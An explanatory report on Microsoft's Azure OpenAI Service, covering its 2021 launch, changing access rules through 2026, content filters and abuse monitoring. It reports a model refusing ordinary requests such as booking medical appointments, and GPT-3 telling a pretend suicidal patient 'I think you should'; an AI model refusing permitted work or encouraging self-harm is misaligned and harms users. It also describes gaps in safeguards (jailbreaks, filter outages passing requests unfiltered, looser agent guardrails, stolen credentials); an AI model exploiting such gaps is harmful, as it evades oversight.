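# Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service: The November 2021 Launch and Its Access Safeguards

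## The November 2021 announcement and what it promised

The Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft announced it on 2 November 2021 at its Ignite conference, and has since folded it into Microsoft Foundry, a platform that carries AI models from many developers. At launch, the service offered OpenAI's GPT-3 language models to invited customers only. As safeguards, Microsoft promised to check what each customer meant to build, provide filters for the model's inputs and outputs, and watch for misuse. The launch is an early case of a large cloud company deciding who may use a general-purpose language model, and for what.

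### GPT-3 and OpenAI's own API

GPT-3 is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia. To improve the quality of the Common Crawl text, the researchers kept pages that resembled trusted reference texts and removed near-duplicates, but the remaining pages could still contain slurs or people's phone numbers.

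The "few-shot" ability in the paper's title attracted businesses. To sort customer complaints by topic, for example, a user writes out a few complaints with their topics, adds a new complaint without one, and lets the model continue the pattern. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as the model could take in at once, and changed none of its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with them. The second score beat other researchers' models that were trained specially for the task and also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 could also write news articles that human judges found hard to distinguish from those written by people.

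The developer sets the task by writing the prompt, so a company that supplies such a model cannot tell from the model what a customer will do with it. The company has to ask customers beforehand or monitor their use afterwards.

OpenAI faced this problem before Microsoft did. In June 2020, it opened a private beta of an API (application programming interface) that let developers' software send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation, without giving developers the model itself (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI had commercial reasons for this, but it also gave the safety reason that a company can cut off access to an API but cannot recall a model it has released openly. By September 2020, every application had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI published the questions its reviewers asked, including how open-ended the application was, who its end users were, and how the developer planned to address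 misuse. It also listed features that could make an application safer, including content filters, active monitoring, limits on length and topic, and a "human in the loop" who checks what the model produces. That list already included most of what Microsoft promised a year later.

The API grew quickly under these rules. According to OpenAI figures in VentureBeat's *GPT-3 comes to the enterprise with Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI Service*, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

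### Microsoft's investment and licence

Microsoft had by then backed OpenAI for two years. In July 2019 it invested $1 billion, and OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for commercialising its technology. Microsoft (2019) said the two companies would also jointly build new supercomputing technology on Azure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hardware that Microsoft provided.

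On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. The word "exclusively" is a little misleading, because other developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI (2020) said the same day that the licence covered Microsoft's own products and services and did not affect the API. In 2021 Microsoft added GPT-3 to Power Apps, where people who cannot program describe what they want and get a formula back. That year GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, worked with OpenAI to launch the coding assistant Copilot, which used a GPT-3 descendant called Codex. Unlike these products, in which Microsoft had chosen the model's purpose, the Azure OpenAI Service would let customers choose it themselves.

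### What Azure added for businesses

The fullest official account of the launch is Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, a post by Jennifer Langston on the company's blog. Its main example is a sports franchise that is making an app for fans. During a game, GPT-3 condenses transcripts of the live television commentary into short highlights, and someone at the franchise picks which ones to put in the app, so a person reviews the model's output before the public sees it. The marketing team uses the same model to brainstorm social media and blog posts, and the developers can use it to turn plain language into code.

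A developer with access to OpenAI's API could have built much the same app without Azure. Microsoft aimed the new service at customers who needed more security, control over who may use the system, private networking, protections for how it handles data, and capacity that grows with demand. John Montgomery, Microsoft's vice president for its AI platform, told VentureBeat that a company not allowed to use its data in a certain part of the world could have the model placed in the region it needed. He said some customers wanted to supply their own encryption keys or manage all their connections centrally, and that the charges would appear on the customer's existing Azure bill.

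Eric Boyd, Microsoft's corporate vice president for Azure AI, grouped these business features with the safeguards. In Axios' *Microsoft adds GPT-3 AI writing model to its cloud service* (2021), he said customers needed "privacy protections and built-in responsible AI controls" before they could put GPT-3 into production, and that Azure provided them. The two serve different purposes. Private networks and encryption keep outsiders away from a customer's data, but they don't affect what GPT-3 writes or stop a customer from using it to write spam.

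### The safeguards as promised

Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI work for Azure AI, explained in Microsoft's post that large language models learn from vast amounts of internet text, which can include vulgar language, racial stereotypes and personally identifying information. She said business customers therefore needed protection against harmful use of the technology and unwanted results.

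Researchers had already produced evidence for both worries. VentureBeat cited a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which argued that GPT-3 could write text that could draw people into far-right extremism, and a Georgetown University group that had used it to generate misinformation. Harm could also be unintentional. The Batch's *GPT-3 for All*, a newsletter item from the week after Ignite, described how the French company Nabla had tried GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. When a pretend patient expressed a wish to die, the model replied, "I think you should." The reply contains no offensive words, so a filter would have to process it together with the patient's message to detect the problem.

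Microsoft's first safeguard was the invitation. The service would initially go to customers planning "well-defined use cases" that incorporated "responsible principles and strategies" for using the technology. A use case is the specific application that a customer says it will build, and a narrow one is easier to judge: a reviewer can think through what might go wrong with game summaries in a way that is impossible for "anything involving text". Langston did not specify whose principles these were. The Batch took them to be Microsoft's own published ones, such as fairness, reliability and transparency, which is the natural reading. (Microsoft later replaced the invitation with an application form, and its access rules changed several more times.)

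Approved customers would get new tools to filter and moderate both users' requests and the model's responses. They could adjust these filters because, as Langston explained, suitable language for a video game character may differ from suitable language for business executives. Microsoft did not say whether customers could turn the filters off entirely or whether it would enforce a minimum level. Without a minimum, the filters would be a convenience for customers and would not protect anyone else. Microsoft also left the filters' purpose unclear, and The Batch described them as a way to adjust how formal the model's language was. The tools may also have been at an early stage, since Microsoft advertised a "new responsible AI system" that filtered out harmful content and helped detect abuse when it opened the service to applications in *Azure OpenAI Service helps customers accelerate innovation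 with large AI models*.

Monitoring was meant to catch misuse that the invitation-only access and the filters missed. Microsoft would provide "safety monitoring and analysis" to identify possible abuse, and would help customers make sure that their own users kept to the intended purposes. Customers' users mattered because Microsoft could vet the sports franchise but had no dealings with the fans who might type into its app. Microsoft did not explain what it would record, who would look at it, or what would happen if someone found abuse. These details affect the privacy that Microsoft promoted in the same post, because anyone reviewing a customer's prompts would have to read them.

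Microsoft also promised guidance on using the models successfully and fairly. The post's only example was keeping people in the loop to judge the quality of the model's text or code. Langston mentioned no penalty for ignoring this advice.

Microsoft was open that all of this was provisional. Bird said that working with the early customers would help the company see how its safeguards performed in practice and adjust them if needed. Boyd expected to learn "what things need more polish". A spokesperson told The Batch that Microsoft would use feedback from the first projects to build safeguards against harmful uses, which suggests that some did not exist yet. Starting with a few selected customers is a sensible way to test unproven safeguards, because it keeps mistakes small. But Microsoft did not commit in the post to publishing what it learned, whereas OpenAI had promised when it launched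 its API to share its findings with users and the wider community.

### What Microsoft left out

A business could not have worked out from Langston's post whether it would get access. Microsoft published no criteria for choosing among interested customers beyond the phrases about well-defined use cases and responsible principles, and it did not list the uses it would permit or refuse. OpenAI had been more specific in its launch post, where it named harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign) as grounds for ending a developer's access.

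The filters were just as hard to assess. Microsoft did not say which categories of harmful content they covered, or how severe a text had to be, or how confident the filter had to be, before the filter acted. It also gave no error rates for harmful text that the filters missed or harmless text that they blocked. Both kinds of error would matter even to the sports franchise. Sports commentary often uses words such as "shot", "attack" and "sudden death", so a crude filter for violence might well block it. The post offered no way to appeal if that happened or if Microsoft turned a customer down. It also did not name the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal requirements for building and releasing AI systems, whose second version the company published in June 2022.

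Microsoft's other material gave even less detail about the safeguards than the launch post, which was marketing, where few companies would print an error rate. The *Book of News*, Microsoft's official guide to the Ignite announcements, described the safeguards only as "responsible AI controls", as did the product notice that Microsoft (2021) issued the next day. In early February 2022, Microsoft's product page, *OpenAI Service PREVIEW*, still limited access to invited customers and listed the price as "coming soon". Microsoft answered a question there about responsible use with two short entries, one on moderation tools and guidance and the other on the invitation itself. It also told readers interested in GPT-3 that they could apply to OpenAI, which had removed its API waitlist on 18 November (OpenAI, 2021). Microsoft's invitation therefore controlled access to GPT-3 on Azure but did little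 to limit who could use the model overall.

The Verge's *Microsoft is giving businesses access to OpenAI’s powerful AI language model GPT-3* (2021) says that its reporter asked Microsoft exactly how the filters worked and whether it had any proof that they reduced inappropriate outputs, but that the company dodged the question.

### How the press and analysts received it

Industry analysts mostly judged the service as a business product. In TechTarget's *Microsoft gives enterprises preview of Azure OpenAI service*, Sid Nag of the research firm Gartner called the security, compliance and scaling features attractive to large companies. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research thought Google and Amazon were ahead and that the service gave Microsoft "a jumpstart". But Mueller's colleague Andy Thurai raised concerns about the model's racist and sexist output, its weakness on complicated queries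 and its environmental cost.

Reporters gave the safeguards more attention and generally reserved judgement. Axios wrote that it remained to be seen how effective they would be at scale, and The Batch said much the same about biased and objectionable output. The harshest commentary, The Next Web's *From Elon’s mind to Bill Gate’s wallet* (2021), called GPT-3 "essentially useless" without hard filters and argued that the model's bias had forced both companies to restrict access. "Useless" is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of apps already running on GPT-3. The point about access is fairer, because Bird's explanation for the invitations began with the contents of the training text.

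Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, made the most detailed criticism, in emails to The Verge. Bender said Microsoft's reassurances lacked substance and objected to the claim that GPT-3 "understands" language, which many experts dispute. Bender also argued that the launch fell short of Microsoft's own principle of transparency because the exact composition of the training data was unknown. That is partly right. Brown and colleagues had published the names, sizes and proportions of the datasets, but described two of them only as "internet-based books corpora".

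Bender's practical advice depended on who would see the output. Writing help for business executives did not seem too problematic to Bender. Bender worried more about a video game character, because its lines would probably reach players without anyone checking them first. Microsoft had used the same two cases to explain why customers should be able to adjust the filters, and customers would presumably want looser filters for the game. Bender recommended that nobody use the service in public-facing ways without extensive testing and humans in the loop.

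## Who could get access, from invitation to model-by-model registration

Microsoft admitted customers by invitation for about half a year. In May 2022 it widened the preview and let businesses apply without an invitation. It later stopped checking most customers' plans but brought registration back for some of the newest models.

### Applying for access

Microsoft handled applications under a policy it calls Limited Access, which requires customers to register and get approval before using the service. The policy also covered Custom Neural Voice, which makes synthetic voices, and Speaker Recognition, which identifies people by their voices. Businesses already using those two products on 21 June 2022 had until 30 June 2023 to name a use case on a form and get approval.

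On 17 January 2023 Microsoft made the Azure OpenAI Service generally available. This term usually means that a company considers a product ready for production use and will support it, but customers still had to apply for access. Microsoft wrote in *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access* (2023) that "more businesses can apply for access", and applicants still had to describe what they meant to build. Mackie (2023) also reported in *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* that Microsoft was limiting and vetting sign-ups. The service by then included GPT-3.5, the coding model Codex and the image generator DALL-E 2, so reviewers had to consider misuse of images and code as well as text.

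### Uses chosen from a list

By July 2024 the application was closer to a checklist than a description. Under Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only "approved enterprise customers and partners" could use the service. An applicant chose the models it wanted, then picked its use cases from a list that varied with those models. It had to formally declare every use it planned and could use the service for nothing else. Microsoft kept "sole discretion" over whom it approved and could ask customers to verify their answers again later.

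A list is quicker to process than a free description, which requires a reviewer to read about a particular product and imagine what might go wrong with it. When applicants choose from a list, Microsoft has already decided which kinds of use it will accept, so the reviewer mostly has to decide whether to trust the applicant. A customer with an unusual idea could have trouble getting access. Microsoft's general guidance for Limited Access features was that customers whose use was not on the form should send feedback so that the company could improve its offerings.

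UT Dallas' *Azure OpenAI Service Onboarding Process* describes registration from the customer's side. University staff copied the ID of their Azure subscription (the account that Azure bills), filed Microsoft's form in the university's name, and agreed to stay within the use case on record.

Customers once had to reapply to the service to add a new use. By July 2024 Microsoft had replaced this with a shorter form on which existing customers could, in Microsoft's words, "quickly add new use cases" by attesting to them. Reapplying had required Microsoft's approval before the new use could begin, whereas an attestation was the customer's own statement, and Microsoft did not explain whether anyone checked it. Some checking may have survived, since UT Dallas told its staff that Microsoft would have to assess additional uses. The form at least gave Microsoft a written record, so a customer that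 had declared only a document search tool and then launched a chatbot would find it hard to argue that its declaration had meant the chatbot.

Under Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, as it stood in November 2024, a customer's application must not "exceed the use case(s) you identified to Microsoft". This rule is unusually easy to enforce because Microsoft would not have to show that anyone was harmed. A company that registered a summarising tool and then used it to draft letters would be in breach even if the letters were harmless.

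### The end of general registration

Microsoft seems to have quietly ended ordinary registration between 21 July and 24 September 2024. *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft's month-by-month log of releases and major documentation updates, has no entry for the change. The best evidence for the date is a thread on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working*, begun by Shitrit (2024). On 20 July, Shitrit could not open the form and got an error message when trying to set up the service without it. A Microsoft employee replied the next day that the form should work now and added another link for applying, so registration was still in force. On 24 September, another user, Jozef Kučerík, found the form closed but noticed new wording in Microsoft's documentation: "all Azure customers are eligible for access to Azure OpenAI models".

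Microsoft took much longer to update its other pages. Its Code of Conduct still required registration that November. In February 2025, Microsoft still told existing customers in its FAQ to attest to each new use. That same month, a customer asked whether the form was gone, and a volunteer moderator confirmed that it was (Efff dd, 2025, *OpenAI per Subscription*). In July 2025, Microsoft's general page on Limited Access still included Azure OpenAI, while a moderator answering Curry (2025), in *How do I request access to open AI*, explained that access to the service was "not gated through forms".

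By December 2025, the contradiction appeared even within a single page, where Microsoft wrote that most models needed no registration form but also that customers must attest "anytime" they wanted to use the service for something they had not originally applied for. It seems more likely that nobody had updated the second statement than that it applied only to customers who had joined under the old system, since it would be odd to hold the longest-standing customers to the strictest rule.

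Microsoft also dropped the use-case clause. On 26 February 2025 it merged three sets of rules into one Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which it revised on 1 April. The revised code has 21 usage restrictions, and none limits customers to a use they have named. Customers must still put controls on inputs and outputs to reduce misuse "beyond the application's intended purpose", but they now decide what that purpose is and can change it without telling Microsoft.

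In its summary of the merger, Microsoft mentions only that it consolidated the documents and "removed redundancies". The clause may well have looked redundant by then, since customers who had joined without a form had never identified a use case to exceed. Microsoft may also have dropped the clause a little before the merger, because one of the three merged documents was a general code for generative AI services. For Limited Access services, Microsoft can still limit uses through "eligibility and use criteria", which it sets out in separate product terms.

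By June 2026, Microsoft treated all Azure customers as eligible for the models it sold unless it indicated otherwise, and it permitted every use consistent with its product terms and Code of Conduct. Two years earlier, customers had been limited to the uses they had registered. Microsoft still required registration for models it designated as Limited Access and for customers who wanted to weaken the filters or the monitoring.

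The old system lasted longer on Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies. In September 2025, a year after Microsoft let ordinary customers skip the form, its *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* still required Azure Government customers to register every use case and allowed only those on its list.

### Registration for particular models

When GPT-4 came to the service in March 2023, even customers that Microsoft had already approved had to apply for it separately. Microsoft did much the same with newer models at about the time general registration ended. In September 2024 it offered OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, models that spend more time working through a request before they answer, to customers who registered and met its "eligibility criteria". At first they could use the models only in an online playground, but in October Microsoft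 let approved customers build them into their own software. It set the same condition for the full o1 in December. Customers already approved for o1-preview went onto a waiting list for o1 without having to apply again.

By 8 March 2025, Microsoft had deleted the registration requirement for o1 and the newer o3-mini, according to *Diff Insight Report* (2025), an automated log of changes to the company's documentation.

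GPT-5 followed the same pattern in August 2025, except that Microsoft required registration for only part of the family. Brady (2025), in Microsoft's round-up for developers, noted that the main gpt-5 model required registration. Microsoft exempted gpt-5-chat and the two smaller versions, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano. In September it required registration for gpt-5-codex, a version for programming, but automatically gave access to customers it had already approved for models such as gpt-5.

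Registration had moved far from the check promised in 2021, when approval depended on what the customer planned to build. Under that last rule, approval applied to the customer instead, so a customer that Microsoft had approved for gpt-5 could start using a specialised coding model without saying anything more about its plans. Microsoft did not explain in its release notes what made a customer eligible.

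Newer models did not always bring new restrictions. Microsoft made the GPT-5.6 series generally available on 9 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), but on 3 September it restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through its Microsoft Foundry Limited Access Program. *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026) announced that availability would expand to "participating customers" over the coming days. *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (futurework.blog, 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to get the model straight after the announcement.

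This restriction was the shortest of all. By the evening of 4 September, the web address of Microsoft's announcement contained the words "now generally available", and by 14 September Microsoft had rewritten the text to offer Astra to "all customers". The limited stage may therefore have lasted about a day, and it cannot have lasted more than eleven days. On 17 November Microsoft (2026) made the upgraded GPT-6.2 Astra generally available from the start. In 2023 customers could still be required to apply after general availability, but under the 2026 rules they presumably did not have to, because every customer is eligible unless Microsoft indicates otherwise.

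### What one firm would have had to do

Suppose a firm wants to build a tool that summarises long contracts for its own lawyers, and later a chatbot that answers its clients' questions about those contracts.

In late 2021 the firm needs an invitation. Microsoft has published no criteria, but the firm's chances look fair because the use is narrow and a lawyer reads each summary before relying on it. In early 2023 the firm can apply without waiting for Microsoft to approach it. It describes the summariser in its application, and Microsoft decides whether to grant access.

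In the first half of 2024, the firm has to be an enterprise customer or partner. It gives its subscription ID, chooses its models, selects summarising as its use if that is listed, and accepts Microsoft's terms. It may have to register twice. Microsoft's *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*, part of a training course, required one registration for early experiments and another for production use, although Microsoft's main page on access described only one. The firm then has to submit a separate form for the chatbot, and it breaks the rules if it launches the chatbot without attesting to the new use.

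In late 2026 the firm signs in to Azure, sets up the service and picks a model. It does not need to fill in a form for the summariser or the chatbot, provided that it leaves the filters and monitoring on and does not choose a Limited Access model. If it had wanted GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it might have had to wait a few days, but it could have used GPT-5.6 in the meantime.

The firm's position has changed most with the chatbot, which speaks to clients and so carries more risk than a summary that a lawyer checks. The 2024 rules at least required the firm to tell Microsoft about the switch. In 2026 the firm must still test its product and provide human oversight under the Code of Conduct, but Microsoft no longer hears about the chatbot before it goes live.

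### Safety and scarce capacity

Microsoft presented its access rules as a safety measure, writing in 2024 that it limited access to protect "the rights of individuals and society". But it also acknowledged that high demand was limiting access, and a company short of computing power has reason to turn customers away regardless of what they plan to build.

The use-case rules are good evidence that safety was part of the reason for restricting access. If Microsoft had only wanted to ration computing power, it could have capped how much text each customer processed, and would have gained little by limiting a customer to one use, such as summarising. The enterprise requirement is harder to interpret. Large companies with contracts are easier to trace and have more to lose if Microsoft cuts them off, but they are also the kind of customer Microsoft most wants.

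Microsoft did not explain in its log of changes why it no longer needed the check in 2024, even though the models had become much more capable than GPT-3. One would expect an explanation if safety had been the only reason for the check. Microsoft could reasonably have decided to rely more on filters and less on forms. In July 2024, the month in which Shitrit was struggling with the form, it strengthened the default filters for new deployments of its GPT models and added protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. But Microsoft did not connect the two changes, and the number of customers is a simpler explanation. By July 2026 it counted more than 100,000 organisations building on Foundry. Reading a proper description from each of them, and another for each new idea, would take many reviewers.

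For o1, limited capacity looks like the better explanation. Microsoft offered it in only two regions and kept a waiting list. It had also described the o1 series as among "the most robust models available" because of OpenAI's added safety measures, which would be odd if it were restricting the models as dangerous. The evidence for GPT-5 is less clear. It also started in two regions, but so did the smaller versions that needed no registration. Small models are usually both cheaper to run and less capable, so exempting them would make sense whether Microsoft was concerned about capacity or risk.

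The case that Microsoft limited access for safety is strongest for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its classification of dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI had also staged its own release, and Microsoft's program may simply have followed that timetable. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. Capacity could also have mattered, because Microsoft at first sold Astra only on a pay-as-you-go basis and had added reserved computing capacity by 14 September. A delay of eleven days at most leaves little time to examine what customers intend to build, but it could still help a company catch a fault in a new model while few people are using it.

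## Content filters and abuse monitoring

Once a customer has access, Microsoft relies on two automatic systems. The content filter checks each prompt and output and can block either. Abuse monitoring looks across many requests for signs that a customer is breaking the rules. Microsoft promised both in 2021 in little detail and has since documented them at length.

### How the filter works

The filter, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, is a set of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) that run alongside the GPT model but are separate from it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category, a classifier rates the text as safe, low, medium or high. The default threshold is medium for all four categories, so the filter blocks prompts and outputs rated medium or high in any of them.

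Microsoft defines each severity level with examples. Under violence, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is rated safe. Fictional violence is rated low if it isn't glorified, graphic depictions and threats are rated medium, and terrorist propaganda is rated high. The ratings depend more on context than vocabulary, so the sports franchise's "sudden death" should pass if the classifiers apply the definitions correctly.

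When the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's application gets an error instead of an answer. When the filter blocks an output, an application that waits for the whole response usually gets an empty one, with a code giving the filter as the reason. If the application shows text as the model writes it, the response breaks off partway, and the user may already have read the beginning. Microsoft charges for blocked prompts and outputs because it has already done the processing.

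When the filter blocks text, the customer decides what its users see instead. Microsoft rates expressions of a wish to die by suicide as medium, so the default filter would probably have stopped the pretend patient's message to Nabla's medical chatbot before GPT-3 could answer it. A real patient would then have seen whatever the developer had prepared for that error, which might have been a crisis line's number or a blank screen.

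If the filter is down or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered. The response contains an error message, but this only helps if the developer has written code to check for it. Letting requests through keeps the product running, which is sensible for game summaries but harder to defend for a chatbot that talks to patients.

By default, Microsoft's other classifiers check for jailbreaks and for outputs that match known text or public code, but not for malicious instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers for text in eight languages, including English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. For agents, which are models that can operate other software, Microsoft offers a preview of checks on what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. An agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its underlying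 model, so a developer who sets strict limits on the model can lose them by giving the agent looser ones.

### One scene under two settings

Suppose a writer at a games studio uses the service to draft a speech in which a bandit chief threatens a captured merchant. The classifier rates the request as low severity because it asks for a violent scene in fiction, but rates the finished speech as medium because the threat is graphic.

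Under the default setting, the request passes and the model writes the speech, but the filter withholds it from the writer and the studio still pays. If the studio raises the threshold for violence to high, the same speech goes through. The studio can make this change without asking Microsoft, and can apply it to outputs alone while leaving the other three categories at medium. Microsoft also lets customers choose a filter for an individual request, so the studio could keep stricter settings for a feature in which players chat with characters.

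Fictional violence is defined as low severity and threats as medium, and a villain's threat fits both definitions. The result depends on which one the classifier applies, so the studio would have to test its own scripts to find out.

A studio would also have to be careful with the names of the settings. A low threshold is the strictest, because it blocks text of low severity and everything above. Microsoft's general guide to guardrails reverses this, labeling low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive", while *Configure content filters* has a table with the correct order. A studio that followed the wrong labels and chose low would block more of its villains' lines and soon notice, but the developer of a children's app who chose high would let more violence through and might not notice until a child saw it.

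### What customers can switch off

Microsoft promised adjustable filters in 2021 without saying whether there would be a minimum level of filtering, and it now enforces one. Any customer can choose among the three thresholds but needs approval to turn a harm filter off or have it report harmful text instead of blocking it, so a filter used without approval should always block text it rates high.

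The minimum covers only the four harm categories. Any customer can turn off the check for jailbreaks, although the harm classifiers still check the model's output after a successful jailbreak. Customers can also turn off the checks for known text and code, but may then lose Microsoft's commitment to defend them against copyright claims.

Few customers can get approval to go further. Microsoft considers only customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. As of December 2025, it was not accepting new "managed" customers, its term for those with an account team. A small publisher of crime novels might have a good reason to turn off the violence filter but be unable to apply.

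On 1 April 2026 Microsoft added "Guardrails for High-Risk Content" to the settings it restricts under Limited Access, according to the *Summary of Changes* for its Product Terms, the contract that governs its services. Microsoft did not define "high-risk" in that entry. The contract lists the phrase alongside modified filtering and modified abuse monitoring, so it most likely means that customers also need approval to change these guardrails.

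Customers approved for Limited Access may use the service only for the purposes named on their registration form. Microsoft can ask them to confirm their answers on the form within ten business days, and can suspend them without notice for breaking the terms. Microsoft dropped the use-case rule for most customers but kept it for those with weakened safeguards, where it is arguably most useful.

A model can refuse a request even when the customer has full control of the content filter. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained of refusals on ordinary requests, such as booking medical appointments, after setting the violence and self-harm filters to their most lenient level. The filter normally returns an error or a cut-off response, so the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" more likely came from the model's own training,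 which Microsoft's filter settings do not change.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

Microsoft defines its severity levels in detail but gives no error rates in its guides to the filter, though it acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. In December 2025 a moderator on Microsoft's external staff told a customer that the default filters can block legitimate inputs, especially those containing personal information. This explanation is odd because none of the four harm categories covers personal information, and Microsoft leaves its separate filter for such data off by default.

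*Watching the Watchers* (2024), an independent study of related products, compared cloud moderation services sold by large technology companies. It tested them on text that people had already labelled, and measured how much harmless text each service flagged and how much hateful or toxic text it missed.

| Text collection | Microsoft: harmless text flagged | Microsoft: harmful text missed | Amazon: flagged / missed | Google: flagged / missed |
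|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 16.4% | 64.0% | 7.2% / 52.0% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| MegaSpeech | 16.9% | 41.9% | 10.4% / 43.9% | 41.3% / 12.0% |
| Jigsaw | 20.4% | 28.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| HateXplain | 63.6% | 10.3% | 46.3% / 20% | 78.2% / 4% |

Microsoft's service did worst on ToxiGen, where it missed nearly two-thirds of the hateful text. ToxiGen includes implicit hate, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. On HateXplain, the service wrongly flagged most of the harmless text. Amazon's service missed less hateful text and flagged less harmless text on both ToxiGen and Jigsaw, so the difficulty of the task does not fully explain Microsoft's results there.

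Harmful requests are presumably rare in ordinary use. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were harmful, a filter with the Jigsaw rates would catch about 72 of them but also block about 20,400 harmless requests, which few businesses would accept. These figures are a poor guide to what an Azure OpenAI customer would experience, however, because business documents are probably much easier to classify than the text in these collections, and thresholds also affect the rates.

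*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. It found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five let through too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The services also blocked too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

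The Microsoft product in that audit was Azure Content Moderator. The current guardrails use classifiers from a newer product, Azure AI Content Safety, which may not have the same faults. Microsoft at least intends the newer classifiers to treat such text differently, since its example of safe text in the hate category is a sentence opposing police violence against Black people.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) comes closer, because it tested Azure AI Content Safety itself. But it used Southeast Asian languages, none of which are among the eight that Microsoft trained and tested its classifiers on, so its results would be weak evidence about English. All three studies tested stand-alone classifiers, whereas a customer of Azure OpenAI also depends on the threshold it chooses and on what the GPT model will write.

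### Monitoring across many requests

The filter assesses each exchange separately, so even thousands of blocked requests from a customer do not change how it handles the next one. Abuse monitoring is meant to catch such patterns. Microsoft scores each customer's use on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. Monitoring also matters when someone other than the customer is sending the requests. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that people had misused the service through stolen customer credentials.

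The scores draw on the same kind of classification as the filter, so classification errors can affect them. A customer that runs a support forum for targets of hate speech might get a worse score than it deserves because its users quote the abuse they have received.

Microsoft reviews flagged prompts and outputs before it acts. By default, an AI model may review a sample of them, a step that Microsoft added to its documentation in November 2024. If the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, a Microsoft employee may read the text. The employee must have a manager's approval and use a secured workstation. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, human reviewers must also be located there.

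Human review requires stored text, so under the Product Terms Microsoft "will temporarily store" customers' inputs and the model's outputs. The clause does not limit storage to suspicious text, although employees may read only what the automated systems have flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. Microsoft keeps the stored text in the customer's chosen geography and separates it by customer resource. It does not specify a number of days in the terms, but a moderator on its external staff put the limit at 30 days in a reply to *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (Lesson, 2026).

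If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or terminate access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

Le (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry*, described running a small batch of requests, after which Azure reported suspicious activity. Le deleted the deployments involved but days later still could not deploy any model. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that the abuse detection system had blocked the account's Azure OpenAI resource, that repeated or very frequent requests could cause this, and that the only remedy was an appeal explaining the intended use. Le seems to have had no chance to explain before the block. The thread does not show whether the block was a mistake, but a new customer testing a legitimate product could easily send many similar requests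 in a short time.

### Customers with confidential data

The content filter conflicts little with confidentiality, because Microsoft does not store prompts or outputs for filtering. Abuse monitoring is more of a problem, because there is a small chance that a Microsoft employee will read what a customer submits. A law firm that uses the service to summarise contracts, for example, may have promised its clients that no outsider will read them.

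In *How can I opt out of human review for my data*, Jeong (2024) wanted to process medical research data under an agreement that, as Jeong understood it, required opting out of human review. A Microsoft employee replied that customers could apply to opt out of both data logging and human review if they met the eligibility criteria and had a "low-risk use case". Microsoft calls this arrangement modified abuse monitoring. Approved customers can confirm that storage is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false".

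After Microsoft approves a customer, AI models may still review text as it passes through, and Microsoft can limit the customer's access if the models detect signs of severe or recurring abuse. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on. For some advanced models, Microsoft may apply stricter criteria before it lets a customer turn monitoring off.

Microsoft concedes that without human review, detection "may be less accurate". Employees normally handle cases that the automated review can't settle, and they can overrule a wrong classification. Without them, Microsoft has to act on doubtful results, which could hurt honest customers, or ignore them, which could help dishonest ones. Limiting the exception to low-risk uses reduces the danger, but risky uses can also involve sensitive data. A hospital that used the service to summarise psychiatric notes, for example, would have a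 strong claim to privacy, but its prompts would often mention self-harm.

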